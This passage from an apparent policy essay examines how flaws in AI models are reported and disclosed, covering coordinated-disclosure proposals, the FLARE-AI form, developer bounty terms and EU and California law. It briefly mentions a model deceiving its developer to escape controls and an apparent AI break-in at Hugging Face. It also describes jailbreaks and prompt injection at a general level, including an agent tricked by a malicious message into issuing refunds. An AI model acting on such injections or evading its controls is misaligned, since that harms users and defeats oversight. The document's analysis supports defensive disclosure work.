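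The announcement also helped the companies by advertising the mathematical ability of their unreleased models to customers and to investors in Anthropic's newly listed shares. As Johnson notes, the companies also used it to argue against restricting American AI companies' research on cryptography. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is reasonable, but if it is right, secrecy will protect users only for a limited time.

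Publicity doesn't fully explain the announcements, however, because the NSA revealed that there had been discoveries three days before the companies described them, and the companies then tried to calm people rather than alarm them. There is now more than the companies' word as evidence that a weakness exists. Any claims they make about how the models found it, and how little human help the models needed, deserve much less credit.

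The two companies could have given outsiders more evidence without publishing their attacks. Each could have published a hash of its report on 5 December, so that readers could later confirm what it knew by that date, although a hash published after the two had compared notes would not prove that they had worked separately. If either attack can run, an independent cryptographer could also create a new key, keep the secret part and ask the company to recover it. A correct answer would show, without revealing the method, that the attack works. If a full attack still takes too much computation, the company could recover a smaller key, as Anthropic did with HAWK. The cryptographer would have to keep the test confidential, because the type of key would reveal which algorithm was weak.

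## Proposed rules for reporting flaws in AI systems

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much to tell the public about the cryptographic weaknesses they had found. Developers have almost as much freedom when an outsider finds a flaw in one of their models. In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors, proposed a common procedure for reporting such flaws. Researchers have since built part of it. Lawmakers in Europe and California have created separate duties that apply mainly after serious harm.

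### The 2025 proposal

According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre complained that people either email the developer about a flaw and the report disappears, or shame the company on social media. Neither ensures that the flaw gets fixed. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose that researchers describe flaws in a standard report and that each developer run a disclosure programme with a safe harbour. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every organisation affected. The proposal covers more than vulnerabilities, since bad mental health advice from a chatbot would also count as a flaw.

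Suppose a researcher finds that four developers' models will answer forbidden questions if she words them as a quiz. Under the proposal, she would proceed like this:

1. She tests the jailbreak with a script. A developer's terms of service may prohibit "automatic data collection", so she relies on its safe harbour.
2. She writes one report. It identifies the models and the times of her tests, explains how to repeat them, and cites the policies that the answers violate. Because the models don't respond the same way every time, she also gives frequencies, such as 41 successes in 50 tries on one model and 6 in 50 on another.
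3. She sends the report to the centre, which forwards it to the four developers. It also alerts companies that have built products on those models.
4. The centre sets a publication date. If three developers block the jailbreak within two weeks and the fourth asks for more time, the centre helps settle whether to extend the date.
5. The centre publishes the flaw and what the developers did about it.

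Today she would have to contact the four companies herself. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected organisation. If she wrote to only one, that company would have little commercial reason to warn its competitors.

The centre would also help people who never report flaws, because a public record of which developers knew about a flaw would make the developers' silence easier to interpret, as Project Zero's list does for software vendors. But the centre would need money, and rival companies would have to trust it with their unpatched flaws. In April 2025 the researchers were still discussing a pilot with possible partners.

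### What FLARE-AI built

A year later, in *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented an online reporting form that works with existing channels instead of replacing them. They had consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and compared 12 reporting systems. Four belonged to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google) and three to security bodies (CERT/CC, MITRE and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency). The other five collect AI flaws or incidents from any source.

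| Feature | Systems that have it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Public disclosure allowed | 9 |
| Coordination with other organisations | 8 |
| Anonymous reporting | 3 |
| A question about whether the flaw is already public | 2 |
| Guidance on reporting child sexual abuse images | 1 |

The top two rows make the developers look more open than they are. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

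The reporting forms range from 7 to 53 questions. Researchers wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and whether the reporter had used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms either have a field for only the model's name or leave an open box for these details.

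A reporter using FLARE-AI first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, further questions depend on these answers. Six are compulsory, and a reporter who wants to give more detail can fill in up to 30 fields. The reporter can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

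The form covers 22 kinds of information by the researchers' count, compared with 8 to 21 for the others. But they chose the categories themselves, and they have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Their early evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers reported real flaws they had already found. These sessions helped to remove confusing questions from the form.

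FLARE-AI provides the standard report and much of the delivery system that the 2025 proposal called for. It doesn't set a publication date or check that a repair works. Reporters can send their report to CERT/CC, which negotiates publication dates, but if they send it only to developers, they have to negotiate the date themselves.

### Where software rules fit AI badly

**Flaws that appear only sometimes.** Litchfield's overflow worked on any unpatched server, but a jailbreak may work on 30 tries in 100. Longpre and Appel propose reporting the frequency. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty instead accepts a prompt injection only if it can be reproduced at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). This keeps staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. If a malicious email has an independent 30% chance of deceiving each user's agent, an attacker who sends it to ten users has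 a 97% chance of deceiving at least one agent (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

A small test can also put a flaw on the wrong side of a pass-or-fail threshold. If the threshold is success in half of all tries, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will still reach it in about 37% of ten-try tests. Reporting how many tries were made and how many succeeded is more useful than reporting a pass or fail. However, the result still depends on the prompts the researcher chose, and someone else's version of the same attack may succeed much more or less often.

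**It is hard to tell when a model's flaw has been fixed.** A software maker can list the versions of a program that contain an overflow, but Longpre and colleagues point out that models have no such sharp boundary between flawed and fixed versions, and that users of a hosted model often cannot tell when its developer has changed it. If the researcher repeats her quiz 50 times after a repair and it fails every time, its true success rate could still be almost 6%. She would need about 300 straight failures to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%, and even then she would have tested only her own wording.

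OpenAI (2025) coordinates publication of a flaw once it has "a solution or sufficient mitigation". That is realistic, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient and can postpone the date by calling its work unfinished. A centre that set the date itself would avoid that problem, because nobody would have to agree that the flaw was gone. But deadlines worked best on software vendors that could patch in time, and if AI developers couldn't block a jailbreak by the deadline, publication would mostly help attackers.

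Several parties may be responsible for the same flaw. A shop's customer-service agent may combine one company's model with another's software, and the shop decides what the agent can access. If a malicious message makes the agent issue refunds, any of the three could have prevented the loss, and each can blame the others. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the products named in the report, and CERT's Vultron protocol tracks the stage each party has reached in handling it. But companies often don't disclose whose model they use, so nobody can compile a complete list of recipients. A company that receives a report along with ten other companies may also assume that somebody else will act.

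In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic wrote that developers needed a process to "disclose to each other any significant risks" they discovered. Such warnings would reach the people who can change the models, but not customers or independent researchers, and the process would depend on competitors being generous.

A published jailbreak may work on models whose developers have never heard of it, whereas a patch for FreeBSD doesn't usually reveal how to break into Windows. Longpre and Appel want the centre to delay publication of such flaws until the affected companies have had time to respond. The slowest company can then delay the warning to everyone else. Sending the report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, sending it to 30 gives a 45% chance of at least one leak. The centre could reduce the harm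 from waiting by naming the products and the deadline early while withholding the technique, as Project Zero does.

### What developers ask of others and what they offer

OpenAI and Anthropic use their models to find flaws in other people's software, so they are also in the researcher's position. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (22 September 2025) explains how the company reports what it finds. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out that company's rules. In May 2026, Anthropic published bounty terms on the platform HackerOne for flaws in its own products.

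| | Flaws the company finds in others' software | Flaws outsiders find in its own products |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's timing | No fixed date | After a fix or "sufficient mitigation", in coordination with OpenAI |
| Anthropic's timing | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | After written confirmation from Anthropic, with no time limit |
| Publication without consent | OpenAI may publish if the maker is unresponsive or too slow | OpenAI asks researchers to keep details private while it works on a fix |
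| Disputes over severity | Anthropic generally defers to the software's maintainer | Anthropic decides whether a vulnerability exists |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could follow its own policy on publishing flaws in other companies' software if those companies adopted the terms it sets for outside researchers. OpenAI reserves the right to publish when a software maker "has not acted with appropriate diligence", but doesn't grant researchers the same right when OpenAI is slow. Under its own HackerOne terms, Anthropic could not publish on day 30 unless the maker had confirmed in writing.

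There are some reasons to treat the two situations differently. A weakness in a model may take months of research to reduce, and OpenAI argued in its security bug bounty terms that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". But both companies also make ordinary programs, such as coding agents, and an engineer can correct faulty code in those. They can fix their hosted services without waiting for customers to install anything, so they should find a deadline easier to meet than the volunteers who maintain much open-source software would.

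Anthropic says in its terms that it supports researchers' right to publish and will never stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. It also offers a safe harbour to researchers who act in good faith, but decides in its "sole determination" whether they did. A researcher who wants to publish over Anthropic's objection therefore cannot be sure of protection.

The HackerOne bounty's terms excluded jailbreaks and gave a separate email address for reporting them. Anthropic opened another programme for jailbreaks after Fable 5 returned. It also has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks too, but the company occasionally runs contests for selected applicants. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single jailbreak made the model answer five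 biology questions. These contests produce useful testing, but the company chooses who takes part and which model they attack.

OpenAI's rules for assigning CVE numbers resemble Microsoft's practice in 2010. Under its policy, OpenAI assigns numbers to flaws that outsiders report but not to those found by its "standard internal security processes". It also excludes "defense-in-depth fixes", the label Microsoft gave to the unannounced repairs in its Exchange update. It generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers.

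Anthropic's shorter deadlines for others may be hard to enforce. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. Some reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, but many projects evidently cannot keep up. Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending large numbers of reports, but a 30-day limit gives them less time for each one.

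Anthropic has also been slow to apply the old 90-day limit. Less than three weeks after the dashboard's launch, VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted ten findings that had passed the deadline without publication. Another 168 were due within a month. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions, so this doesn't prove it broke its rules. But a deadline with private exceptions puts less pressure on a maker than one whose results anyone can count, and outsiders learn less from it.

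In May 2026 Anthropic loosened its restrictions on what its partners in Project Glasswing could do with the flaws they found using Mythos Preview. Quartz (2026) reports that the change followed pressure from lawmakers, including a letter from Representative Josh Gottheimer, who argued that no organisation "should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks.

### What the law requires

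Until September 2026, companies treated vulnerability disclosure as mainly voluntary (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). Since 11 September, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected hardware and software to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The first notice is due within 24 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide.

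The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty extends to old products, even those the maker no longer supports. The duty depends on what the maker knows, so makers don't have to search old products for flaws. They must report to authorities and also inform affected users. Because a central list of exploited, unpatched flaws would attract attackers, a further measure lets authorities delay circulating a report, as cyberresilienceact.eu describes in *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026).

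This law would probably not have required Anthropic to report what Guan found, since nobody is known to have used his attack on a real project. It applies to programs that people install, such as coding agents, and to the online services those programs need. It mostly does not cover chatbots that people use only through a website. A stricter duty begins on 11 December 2027, when makers will have to publish information about a vulnerability once they have released a fix, although they may wait until users have had a chance to install it. That should make it illegal to fix a vulnerability in a covered product without ever disclosing it.

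The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A jailbreak that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident, so a developer can usually keep it private.

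California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, comes closest to regulating developers' statements. It forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

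SB 53's ban on false statements is narrow because it covers only catastrophic risk. It probably wouldn't apply if a developer falsely said that its browser agent resisted malicious emails, since the risk there is ordinary theft. A false claim that a classifier blocked help with biological weapons would be more likely to qualify. The law also excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that called its safeguards "robust" after an easy test might therefore avoid a penalty, while one that concealed a failed test would be more likely to face one. Readers still learn no more from vague praise like "robust" than they did before the law.

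SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition of a critical safety incident requires that somebody was hurt, but one part covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face met that test. Federal politicians may also narrow the state's role. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

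At the federal level, cooperation is mostly voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, told agencies to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. It checks reports, removes duplicates and helps decide which flaws to patch first. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them.

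Gold Eagle mainly handles flaws that AI finds in software, so it is no substitute for Longpre's centre. It could cover a hole in a coding agent's sandbox, but a jailbreak fits poorly. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), an earlier guide to voluntary sharing, explicitly excluded AI safety. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations set priorities. Companies also worried about losing legal protection for sharing such information. In September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) warned that the 2015 law providing this protection would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

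### Who may contradict a developer

Requiring developers to tell the truth works better if someone can discover a lie and report it. Longpre and Appel distinguish between a developer's staff, its contractors, and independent researchers. Independent researchers have the most freedom to publish, but they usually see only the finished product. Staff and contractors see more, but the developer can end their access or employment.

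Developers that sign the European code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test in good faith and publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow the developer's disclosure policy. That policy may not delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the danger. This is much better for evaluators than Anthropic's HackerOne terms, which set no limit. But the code covers systemic risks from the most capable models, so a researcher who found an ordinary flaw in a coding agent could not count on its protection.

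Government testers have more standing but still depend on access. UK AISI tested Fable 5 before its release but reportedly did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before that model came out. A rushed schedule or a shortage of testers could explain this, so the missing access is not evidence that the safeguards were weak. But it meant buyers could not compare Anthropic's launch claims for Mythos 5.1 with the institute's findings, as they could for Fable 5.

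Under the US order of 2 June, developers could voluntarily let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence. But ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Fable 5 off the market, so developers may feel less free to decline than the text suggests. The government's access also comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so officials might learn that a company's public claim is wrong and be unable to say so.

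Employees often know about flaws first. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

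The three researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that had reviewed part of the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

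Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the rules and the messages. OpenAI would deny punishing dissent whether or not it had done so, and dismissed employees have reputations to defend. Korbak's account is more specific, and METR could confirm what he sent, but METR might not know whether he had permission to send it. Both accounts could be partly true if he broke a confidentiality rule while doing work that required him to share information.

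Under SB 53, a developer may not punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company, but not to private evaluators such as METR. If one of these employees thinks an evaluator has been given misleading information, they can safely tell a regulator if the danger is grave enough, but SB 53 does not clearly protect them if they correct the evaluator directly.
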